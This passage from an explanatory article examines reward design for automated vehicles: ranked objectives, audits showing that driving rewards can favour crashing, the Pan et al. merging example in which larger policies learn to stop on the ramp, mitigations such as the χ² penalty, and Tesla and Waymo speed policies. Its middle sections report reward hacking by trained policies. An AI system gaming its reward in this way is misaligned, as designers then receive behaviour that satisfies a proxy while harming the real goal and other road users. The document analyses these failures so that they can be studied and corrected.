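Tercan and Prabhu's alternative applies the ranking to changes in the policy instead of to single actions. For each goal, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves that goal fastest. If following a lower-ranked goal's gradient would make a higher-ranked goal worse, the algorithm removes the part of the gradient that conflicts. For example, suppose the network has two parameters, the higher goal's gradient is (1, 0) and the lower goal's is (−1, 1). The −1 would make the higher goal worse, so the algorithm removes it and follows (0, 1).

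Even this direction can harm the higher goal slightly, because each update is a step of finite size. Tercan and Prabhu therefore add a safety margin by tilting the direction a little towards the higher goal's gradient. They trained the method ten times on each of two maze tasks that the older algorithms fail to solve. In seven runs on one task and four on the other, it found a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of test episodes, so it can solve these tasks but not reliably.

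*LPPG-RL*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, builds on the same idea and needs no thresholds, which are hard to set without knowing what scores are achievable. In each update, it picks a goal at random and computes the direction closest to that goal's gradient that does not harm any higher-priority goal. The random choice gives the top goals as much training as the lower ones. Without it, an agent may spend its early training near an easy, low-priority target and never learn enough about the more important goals.

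The team tested the method on a point that moves across a flat map. The point has to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a target behind it, in that order. All the methods nearly always stayed on the map. Their average scores on the other two goals, over ten training runs, were:

| Method | Avoiding the obstacle (best possible: 0) | Reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | −19 | 714 |
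| Skalse and colleagues | −20 | 740 |
| *LPPG-RL*, without random choice of goal | −12 | 704 |
| *LPPG-RL* | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method kept clear of the obstacle, and its score for reaching the target was about 40 per cent lower. Some of this loss comes from going round the obstacle. The paper does not give the best possible score without touching the obstacle, so how much of the loss is due to the method itself is unknown. The other methods also rank their goals, but in practice they sacrificed a higher-ranked goal to a lower one.

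The tests involved no traffic and only fixed rankings. One variant with two targets also shows why even supporters of ranking may not want to apply it strictly. Both Tercan and Prabhu's method and *LPPG-RL* scored 97 for staying on the map and 0 for avoiding the obstacle. On the more important target, Tercan and Prabhu's method scored 603 and *LPPG-RL* scored 591, while on the less important one they scored −39 and 426. A strict ranking favours Tercan and Prabhu's method because it scored 12 points more on the more important target. The *LPPG-RL* paper counts a goal as complete once the score is good enough, and by that standard only its own method completed all four goals.

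## Trade-offs that designers did not intend

Weights and rankings both balance scores, but a score may be only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the designer's real goal. A policy can then earn a high reward while doing badly on the real goal, giving up something the designer never meant to trade. Researchers call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair, because the policy has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

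### When a crash scores better than staying parked

In 2021, Knox and colleagues audited driving rewards from 19 publications and examined ten in detail. Only one of those ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive, so they had to write to the researchers about the other nine.

The simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Both scores could be estimated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed the higher score.

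A reward published after the audit shows how this happens. At every time step, *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds the car's speed in m/s to the reward and subtracts 0.1 to keep the car moving. It also subtracts 200 for a collision. With no penalties for steering or lane position, a car at the desired speed of 8 m/s gets 7.9 points per step. If it crashes after 26 steps, its total is 5.4 points, compared with −2.6 for a car that stayed parked.

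The same reward encourages extreme speeding. It subtracts 10 points per step for exceeding 8 m/s, however large the excess. At 18 m/s the extra points for speed cancel this penalty, so on a clear, straight road any speed above that scores better than the desired speed. A penalty of more than one point for each m/s of excess would prevent this.

*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a nearly identical reward but also subtracts 200 points at each step where the time to collision is below a threshold. A crash that follows ten such steps brings the total penalty to 2,200 points. This is a large improvement, but a car could still offset that penalty with about 275 steps of normal driving.

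### How much crashing a reward accepts

Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. This is the break-even point from the expected-utility argument, converted into a distance. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the same kind of example with simple numbers: 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

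10·p − 50·(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, or five successful drives for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert the ratio as follows:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful drive

The 0.5 is there because the crash happens halfway through the drive. For a 3 km drive, like the truck's, driving scores higher than parking under this reward as long as the car covers more than 16.5 km per collision.

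For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions in the United States. Their lowest safety benchmark is a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose risk they estimated by multiplying the collision rate for that age group by 37. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as this driver and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards.

The comparison is rough, because one of the nine rewards was for a racing game and a simulator may count minor bumps that nobody would report to the police. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

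Nobody appears to have repeated the calculation for a later set of rewards. The closest successor is the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues, which describes flaws in published rewards but does not score the rewards. The audit is therefore evidence about rewards up to 2021, though the later examples above show that some newer rewards also fail its first test.

Designers keep some penalties low so that a half-trained car doesn't learn to stand still. For this reason, the 2022 reward sets only a small penalty for leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Changing weights this way can help, provided the final weight is right.

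Ranking collisions first would reverse the result of the first test, but the car would never move unless the designer allowed some slack in the probability of a crash. Choosing that slack raises the same question as the break-even point.

### Rewarding habits instead of results

Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits associated with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles. A habit can conflict with the result it is meant to produce. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In one of the audited studies, the racing cars missed the best line through the track because their reward kept them in the centre.

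If a car uses more fuel to avoid a collision, it trades one real goal for another, and the drive may be better overall. Keeping to the centre of the lane has no value in itself. Ranking the goals limits the damage. If avoiding collisions ranks above avoiding lane changes, the car will change lanes to get away from a pedestrian, but this works only because the higher goal measures the right thing.

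### The car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the reward itself is wrong. They distinguish three kinds of error:

- Wrong weights: the reward includes the right goals but misjudges their relative importance.
- Wrong measure: the reward uses a different quantity to represent a goal, such as average speed in place of commute time.
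- Wrong scope: the reward measures the right quantity in too few places or for too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on highways, for instance, it may push congestion onto local streets.

Their traffic experiments use Flow, an extension of the SUMO simulator. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving. The policy controls the acceleration of a few automated cars and observes their positions and speeds, along with those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The researchers trained policies on four flawed rewards and evaluated them on the true one, which favours short commutes and little acceleration:

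| Error | Flawed reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong measure | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Average speed is a bad substitute for commute time when cars have to merge from a ramp onto a highway. Suppose 20 cars are driving on the highway at 30 m/s and one automated car is on the ramp.

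1. If the automated car merges, the others have to make room. Suppose all 21 cars then drive at 27 m/s, so the average speed is 27 m/s.
2. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 continue at 30 m/s. The average is 20 × 30/21, or 28.6 m/s.
3. The reward is therefore higher when the automated car stops.
4. Over 3 km, merging would have cost each of the other drivers 11 seconds. By stopping, the automated car saves them this time but never arrives, so the average commute time grows without limit.

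With these numbers, merging raises the average speed only if it slows the traffic by less than 30/21, or 1.4 m/s.

Pan and colleagues trained networks of very different sizes on this reward. The smaller networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly, while the larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. The smaller networks drove better because they failed to find the behaviour with the highest reward, so a designer who tested only a small network would have seen nothing wrong.

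The change was abrupt, so it is hard to predict from a trend. More precise control can have a similar effect. When the researchers let the policy choose its acceleration in finer steps, the flawed reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

The harmless result for acceleration shows that a wrong weight doesn't always cause bad driving, but a separate benchmark gives some reason for caution. In it, the team labelled 7 of 10 merging-road policies trained with wrong weights as problematic, and didn't say which weight was wrong. One of the researchers assigned these labels by comparing the policies with each other, so they don't necessarily contradict the table.

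The team also tested whether software could detect a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted small network. A detector that guesses at random would rate a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one half the time. For the policies trained on average speed, the three detectors did so 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time. Two of them were hardly better than guessing, even though a person watching the ramp would notice the stationary car at once.

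### Why a ranking does not get the car moving

Average speed is the wrong measure here, and no change to its rank or positive weight would fix that. Ranking it below safety would still favor stopping on the ramp, since a stopped car avoids the risk of merging. Lowering its weight relative to acceleration would also favor stopping, because a stationary car doesn't accelerate.

Weighting and ranking also cannot correct a reward with the wrong scope, because neither makes it count cars outside the monitored area. If the weights are wrong, however, a larger penalty for lane changes, or ranking their avoidance above speed, would reduce unnecessary ones. With a strict ranking, a car might stay behind a slow vehicle indefinitely.

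Several merging studies use rewards that make waiting on the ramp costly:

- *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025) describes a reward that combines average speed with a penalty for the length of the queue on the ramp.
- *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues and adds a penalty that grows as a waiting car approaches the end of the acceleration lane.
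- *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) scores the average speeds on the highway and on the merging lane separately.
- *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) rewards the car for completing the merge.

These terms need suitable weights too. In the example above, stopping raises the average speed by 1.6 m/s, so the penalty for one waiting car must outweigh that gain. Separate averages for the highway and the merging lane make the problem easier to avoid, because if both count equally, stopping gains 3 m/s on the highway but loses 27 m/s on the merging lane.

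Average speed is sometimes the goal itself rather than a proxy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the average speed of all vehicles as one of its true rewards for traffic control. By that standard, the car on the ramp would be behaving as intended. Whether a reward is flawed therefore depends on what the designer wants, which someone has to state separately from the reward.

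### Keeping the policy close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look for a way to use a flawed reward without correcting it. They start from a base policy, here a model of human driving. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a good proxy. This correlation no longer holds when a car stops on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

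This also helps to explain why the two studies differ on the merging case. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward for policies in training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one for human-like driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. Training then maximises

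J_proxy − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²)

J_proxy is the expected return on the proxy, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. A strong correlation allows a smaller penalty. χ² measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. For each situation and action, it divides the new frequency by the old one and subtracts 1, then averages the results, weighting each by its new frequency.

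Rare behaviour therefore incurs a very large penalty. Suppose human drivers spend 0.1 per cent of the time stopped on a ramp, and a new policy spends half its time stopped there. If all other behaviour counts as one category, √χ² is about 16. If the new policy instead doubles the time spent braking gently from 1 to 2 per cent, √χ² is 0.1.

In the merging environment, where the true reward is the negative of total commute time, the results were:

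| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None (human-like base policy) | −2.28 |
| Average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Average speed, with a χ² penalty on actions only | −1.29 |
| Average speed, with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the policy did 25 times worse than the base policy. With the best penalty, it achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. Penalising only differences in actions worked nearly as well here. Penalising only differences in situations gave −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

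These figures are for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward among those the team tried. A designer who has only the proxy cannot choose the strength this way, and the formula for λ requires a correlation that the designer can at best estimate. The method also preserves the faults of the base policy. If the human drivers in the truck example often drove at 83 km/h, the penalty would do little to stop the truck from doing the same.

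Designers would still need good measures even if they capped bad behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints shift the difficulty from designing the reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. A cap on each car's waiting time would get the car off the ramp, but a designer would have to foresee the problem to add one.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend this work in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and report better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues across five environments. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the new method optimises the worst case directly.

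Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct the proxy reward in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A person compares drives by the current policy with drives by a reference policy, and the algorithm uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the reward. The correction mainly lowers the score of the worse drive, on the assumption that most harmful errors come from rewarding bad behaviour too highly. For the car on the ramp, it would lower the reward for waiting.

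The team reports that this usually takes far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But in the experiments, a statistical model generated the preferences. Real people may be less consistent, and they can correct only the faults they notice in the drives they see.

### Penalising the braking that recovers energy

A wrong measure can also defeat an attempt to save energy. An electric car recovers some energy when it brakes, but many rewards penalise acceleration and braking alike. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, compared such a penalty with one based on power. Their simulated car weighs 1,500 kg, follows a winding path at up to 8 m/s and stops at the end. The two penalties are

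e_simple = |a| / a_max

e_energy = (max(P, 0) − 0.65·max(−P, 0)) / P_scale

Here a is the acceleration, P is the power at the wheels and P_scale is a scaling constant. The factor 0.65 is the share of braking energy that the car recovers. When the car brakes hard enough for P to become negative, the second penalty also becomes negative and acts as a reward.

When the car brakes at 2 m/s² from 8 m/s, the simple penalty is 0.8, the same as for accelerating at that rate. The power at the wheels is about −22.6 kW, of which the car recovers 14.7 kW, and the second penalty rewards this recovery. Needless acceleration still incurs a net energy penalty, because the car recovers only 65 per cent of the energy when it brakes again.

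Sabaa and Emam also gave some policies a preview of the curves and target speeds up to 30 metres ahead. For comparison, they used a conventional controller that plans five seconds ahead. The table shows the energy recovered as a share of the energy used to drive the wheels:

| Controller | Energy recovered | Typical deviation from path |
|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 9.3% | 0.46 m |
| Simple penalty and preview | 23.1% | 0.31 m |
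| Power-based penalty | 32.7% | 0.40 m |
| Power-based penalty and preview | 47.9% | 0.31 m |
| Conventional planner | 59.9% | 0.47 m |

The power-based penalty increased recovery with and without the preview, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding braking. The rest of the reward already penalises acceleration, so adding the simple penalty triples the weight on acceleration from 0.15 to 0.45. The table also shows only one training run per policy and one starting position.

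Recovered energy is a poor measure of efficiency. A simple steering controller in the same study recovered 25.2 kilojoules, slightly more than the conventional planner's 25.0, but it used much more energy to drive. Its net consumption was 32.5 kilojoules, compared with 16.8 for the planner and 25.9 for the learned policy with the power-based penalty and preview. Rewarding recovered energy alone would encourage the car to speed up just so that it could brake.

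Taken literally, the truck's energy formula also credits braking with returning all of the truck's kinetic energy. Braking from 80 km/h to a standstill would earn a credit of about 1.51 euros, the price of that energy. If the truck recovered 65 per cent, the recovered energy would be worth only 0.98 euros, so the reward would be 53 cents too high for each stop.

### An energy weight that starts at zero

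Sabaa and Emam changed the weights in five stages and introduced the energy penalty only in the last one:

| Stage of training | Speed error | Distance from path | Acceleration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First curves | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Full path with stop | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Recovery from disturbances | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Energy saving | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

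In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training, the car with the full schedule consumed a net 26.9 kilojoules, compared with 47.5 to 63.7 for three shorter schedules. But it strayed 0.38 metres from the path, slightly further than the 0.31 to 0.33 metres with the shorter schedules.

Sabaa and Emam attribute the saving to adding the energy penalty after the car had learned to follow the path. But none of the shorter schedules included that penalty, so the comparison shows only that the car uses less energy when the last stage is included. It does not test whether an energy penalty from the start would have worked as well.

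Staging would not correct the simple braking penalty, because the penalty discourages useful braking whenever its weight is above zero. Ranking it below safety and speed limits would limit the harm, since the car would still brake to avoid a collision or obey a limit. But among equally safe and legal options, the car would choose the one with the least braking, even if another used less energy.

### The traffic behind an energy-saving vehicle

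Most of the rewards discussed so far count only the vehicle's own time and energy. A car that saves energy by driving slowly may delay the people behind it. In Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), *Eco-driving framework for hybrid electric vehicles in multi-lane scenarios*, a fuel-cell car drove 14 per cent slower on average and used 86 per cent less hydrogen. The policy also controlled the car's engine power, so the lower speed presumably accounts for only part of the saving.

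Slowing the truck by 14 per cent, from 80 km/h to about 69 km/h, saves 19 cents of electricity over 3,000 metres but adds 22 seconds. If a vehicle behind cannot overtake and its driver's time is also worth 50 euros an hour, that driver loses 31 cents' worth of time. A single follower can therefore lose more than the truck saves on energy, although driving slowly also saves the follower some energy.

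The available measurements mostly concern the energy use of other traffic, and they are fairly favourable. *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) reports a vehicle-in-the-loop test, which combines a real vehicle with simulated traffic. A human driver used 14 to 22 per cent less fuel behind automated vehicles that received traffic-light timings. When the automated vehicles had no such connection, human drivers saved no fuel on average.

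On a simulated highway, automated vehicles can smooth stop-and-go traffic by matching the speed of traffic further ahead. *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (2022) found that this raised the energy efficiency of the whole road by up to 15 per cent and removed most of the traffic waves. Slowing down early can help the vehicles behind, at least where they would otherwise brake and accelerate again.

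Few studies seem to measure delay directly. In the junction study by Jayawardana and Wu, average speed rose by 20 per cent when every car used the eco-driving policy, which suggests that saving energy need not slow traffic down. But the merging case shows that a few vehicles can face long delays even when average speed rises, so a fair test would also report the longest waits.

*Adaptive Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Considering Human Behavioral Diversity* (2022) addresses part of the problem by including the energy use of human-driven vehicles in the objective. A designer could add their travel time in the same way. Reordering the truck's own goals would protect the traffic behind it only by chance. If travel time ranks above energy, the truck drives at 80 km/h and does not delay other trucks, but a car with a higher speed limit may still be stuck behind it. The reward does not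 increase when the truck lets the car pass.

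## Who decides the order, and how it is applied to speed limits

A legislature sets the speed limit, the developer decides how the limit enters the vehicle's reward, and an operator or passenger may choose how fast the vehicle drives. These parties can disagree about whether the limit is a constraint, a highly ranked rule or one goal to be weighed against others. Other drivers, such as those stuck behind a slow truck, have no say in the reward.

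On the empty highway, a fixed penalty, a strict constraint and a high rank for the speed limit can each hold the truck at 80 km/h. If the driver's time becomes more expensive, the fixed penalty can fail to prevent speeding, but the constraint and the high rank still work. A strict constraint forbids exceeding the limit even briefly to prevent a crash, while a ranking that puts avoiding collisions first requires it.

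### Speed and crash risk

The case for strict compliance rests mainly on crash statistics. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* (2018), a report from an intergovernmental body with 59 member countries, presents two models. In the older power model, traffic that moves 1 per cent faster has about 2 per cent more injury crashes and 4 per cent more fatal ones. The newer exponential model fits the data better at high speeds:

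A₂ = A₁ · e^(β·(v₂ − v₁))

A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of crashes before and after a change in average speed from v₁ to v₂, in km/h. The coefficient β is 0.034 for injury crashes and 0.045 for fatal crashes. For deaths, A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of people killed, and β is 0.065.

If all the traffic on a road sped up from 80 km/h to 86.5 km/h, the truck's cheapest speed, each trip would take about 8 per cent less time, but the model predicts 25 per cent more injury crashes, 34 per cent more fatal crashes and 53 per cent more deaths. The model describes the average speed of traffic, not the speed of one truck, but *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) found the same relationship for individual drivers.

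These figures let us treat speeding purely as a cost. Suppose the truck's reward counts each death as a cost of 11.6 million euros, the value of a statistical life used earlier, and ignores injuries. If trucks at 80 km/h are involved in one death every 460 million kilometres, the cheapest speed is 80 km/h. The legal limit does not enter the calculation, so the cheapest speed is below the limit if deaths are more frequent and above it if they are rarer.

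Supporters of strict compliance therefore need a further argument, about authority. According to the International Transport Forum, politicians and planners balance safety against mobility when they set a limit. A developer who weighs the same interests again, using different weights, overrules them. The developer also has a stake in the result, since customers pay for shorter trips while pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk. In the opinion piece *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*, planning researcher Moran (2025) argues from the pedestrian's side that robotaxis that keep to the limit make streets less frightening.

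### The case for matching traffic

Many human drivers exceed the speed limit. The European Commission's *Road safety thematic report speeding* (2021) reports that 67 per cent of Europeans admit to exceeding the limit on a rural road in the previous 30 days. It lists matching the speed of surrounding traffic first among five main reasons for speeding. Waymo (2023), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, measured speeds in San Francisco and Phoenix over ten days and found that vehicles were speeding as much as 47 per cent of the time.

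An automated vehicle that obeys the limit can therefore be slower than most traffic. People who want it to keep up with traffic argue that speed differences cause crashes. The evidence for this depends on whether it concerns a single vehicle or a whole road.

American studies from the 1960s and 1970s found a higher crash risk for drivers who were either faster or slower than average. But these studies counted vehicles that were slow because they were manoeuvring, and the manoeuvre, rather than their low speed, probably made them more likely to crash. *How do speed differences affect road safety*, a summary by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that newer studies without such cases find a higher risk only for faster drivers. Aarts and van Schagen (2006), in *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes*, called the evidence on much slower vehicles inconclusive.

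The argument has more support for whole roads. The International Transport Forum describes a review of thirteen studies that used sensors in the road surface to reconstruct traffic just before crashes. Almost all of them found more crashes when speeds varied more, although the size of the effect differed too much between studies to average. Most of these crashes probably caused only property damage.

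Both findings can be true. A slow truck might prompt other drivers to brake or overtake, and they might crash without touching it. Studies that compare the speeds of crashed vehicles with those of other vehicles would not link such a crash to the truck's low speed.

This doesn't mean the truck should speed up. Speeding up would bring it closer to the speed of the fastest vehicles but further from the speed of those that obey the limit, and it would make any crash more severe. Dahl, a member of a traffic safety commission, makes a similar point in the newspaper column *Should I keep up with flow of traffic* and blames the drivers who speed past. The International Transport Forum recommends reducing both speeds and speed differences. A truck that obeys the limit helps reduce speeds, but it may increase speed differences until other drivers slow down.

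The case for matching how people drive is stronger for behaviour other than speed. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, describes a method for making an automated vehicle statistically indistinguishable from human drivers in the same situation. It warns that a car that brakes for harmless obstacles annoys other road users and can endanger them. But the two projects behind the method studied left turns and roundabouts. If a developer applied the method to speed, the vehicle would learn to break the limit about as often as people do.

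### What people choose when asked

If experts and companies disagree about the order of the goals, a developer could ask the public. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) did this for Motional, a self-driving car company, in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. Annotators watched two videos of the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving.

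The 65 annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America and passed a test with easy pairs. Together they made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs.

For 763 pairs (45 per cent), more than nine out of ten annotators made the same choice. For 180 pairs (11 per cent), the majority was no larger than 60 to 40.

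The researchers then tested how well several models predicted the crowd's preferences. Each model received scores for how badly a drive violated 14 rules. One model was a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data. It left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. It agreed with the crowd on 78.9 per cent of the other pairs. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's overall verdict 84.1 per cent of the time.

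To compare all the models on every pair, the researchers let a small decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions learned from the data, settle the pairs that the rulebook left open:

| Model | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement where annotators were nearly unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 82.3% | 93.3% |
| Weighted sum of violations | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% |
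| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% |

The weighted sum and the rulebook did about equally well overall, given that results varied by two or three points between test sets. This is a good result for the rulebook, because the weighted sum had learned its weights from the crowd's choices. But no model that uses only these 14 scores can show whether people think in weights or ranks.

Individual cases show the weaknesses of both approaches. In one scenario, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that option higher, but the weighted sum and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian higher. In another, the car either drives far too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second option, but the rulebook ranked the first higher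 because it puts staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, however small the violation. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule below some threshold learned from data, which would be a form of slack.

The study provides little evidence about speed limits. Experts, not the crowd, ranked the limit near the bottom of the rulebook, well below the rules on collisions, pedestrians and right of way. Helou and colleagues also note that people find it hard to judge speed in a simulation. The videos showed only two simple environments in sunny weather, without traffic lights or bicycles.

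Two more recent studies collected views on automated driving, but neither appears to have asked people to rank the speed limit against travel time. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments* (Golchoubian and Lashgarian Azad, 2025) surveyed 116 people about an automated golf cart among pedestrians. Respondents expected the cart to follow common traffic rules even where there was no marked road. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) gathered the views of experts, one of whom called safety non-negotiable but added that an uncomfortable passenger might intervene and create a new risk.

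People might also answer a survey differently depending on the role it gives them. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes research that found a "striking mismatch" between what people want for society and for themselves. For example, the same person may want other people's cars to obey the limit but their own to keep up with traffic.

### Speed profiles in Tesla's cars

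Tesla lets the driver choose. Its driver assistance system steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself but requires constant supervision. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes five speed profiles:

| Profile | Tesla's description, in short |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lanes rarely |
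| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more lane changes |

The car also takes into account posted limits, the speeds of other vehicles, navigation data and records from other Teslas. The selected profile carries over to the next trip. The available profiles vary by market. The Driven, an Australian news site, tested the software in June 2026 and listed the profiles from Sloth to Hurry but not Mad Max.

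In an earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter, Standard was the default profile, and drivers could set how far above the detected limit the car could go, as a percentage. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile instead of this offset, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. The new default is more cautious, but a driver who picks Hurry no longer sets the percentage, and the manual's descriptions of the faster profiles do not state how far above the limit the car can go.

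The manual also does not explain how the profiles work. They resemble the adjustable style weights of a preference-conditioned policy, but Tesla could equally have trained separate policies or changed a target speed in a conventional planner. Sloth's speed is not enough to determine whether the software treats the limit as a constraint or as a large penalty.

Claims Journal (2025) reported that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) contacted Tesla about Mad Max in October 2025. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the system, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The investigation covers traffic violations in general, such as running red lights, rather than the speed profiles specifically.

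Tesla has promised that its cars in Europe will exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 per cent, according to the Swedish news report *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* (Dagens PS). Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have given provisional approval, and the report mentions speculation that an EU vote could follow in December 2026. A 10 per cent margin would make the limit a constraint, but a looser one than the law sets. It would not slow the truck down, because it would allow 88 km/h and the truck's cheapest speed is 86.5 km/h.

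### Robotaxis and the posted limit

Waymo gives its passengers no such choice. It says that its software, unlike human drivers, "is designed to follow applicable speed limits". According to Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed*, the cars drive more slowly at construction sites, for example, and may go slightly above the limit to change lanes. When Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways, it allowed its cars to exceed the limit there only "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances", according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*, which cites CNBC.

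With these exceptions, the stated policy is closer to a highly ranked rule than to a strict constraint. This describes only the driving, which the software could produce with a speed cap and hand-written exceptions, a ranking, or a sufficiently large penalty. Unusually, nuTonomy has stated publicly, through Censi and colleagues, that it used ranked rules on its own cars.

The freeway policy is currently little used. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, and that the company then suspended interstate driving across the country. In one incident, a Waymo car tried to drive past a traffic break, in which police cars weave across all lanes to slow the vehicles behind them. The police set the pace during a traffic break regardless of the posted limit, so a vehicle that ranks the limit first still needs a higher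 rule about police instructions and the ability to recognise when that rule applies.

Tesla's robotaxis seem to follow a different policy. Sherwood News describes several videos in which they drive at least five miles per hour over the limit. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*, which relays a report by Electrek, NHTSA opened a case on 9 October 2026 to consider a petition about speeding in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and cites three videos. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to start a formal investigation. The videos show how some cars drove on some occasions, but not whether the software allowed speeding to shorten trips or failed to recognise the lower limit, which would be a fault in perception rather than priorities.

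No U.S. federal performance standard settles this question yet. Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA is speeding up work on the first such standards for automated vehicles. It argues that manufacturers should have to identify conditions in which ordinary rules conflict with emergency directions or people's safety, and demonstrate what the vehicle does in each. For speed limits, manufacturers would have to publish the exceptions and their order under this proposal, but not necessarily the reward function.

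### The driver's override in the European Union

The European Union has detailed rules for a simpler technology, intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and prompts the driver to keep to it. Every new car sold in the EU needs such a system by 2024, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, an article by the European road safety group ETSC.

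The European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* describes four kinds of feedback that manufacturers can choose from. Two start with a visual warning and add a sound or a vibration if the driver doesn't respond. The third pushes the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, and the fourth gently reduces the car's speed. With the last two, the driver can override the system by pressing the pedal slightly harder.

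The law also lets the driver switch the system off, but Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation* explains that it must come back on every time the car starts. A driver who always wants to speed therefore has to switch it off on every trip, whereas a Tesla driver who selects the Mad Max profile keeps it until they choose another.

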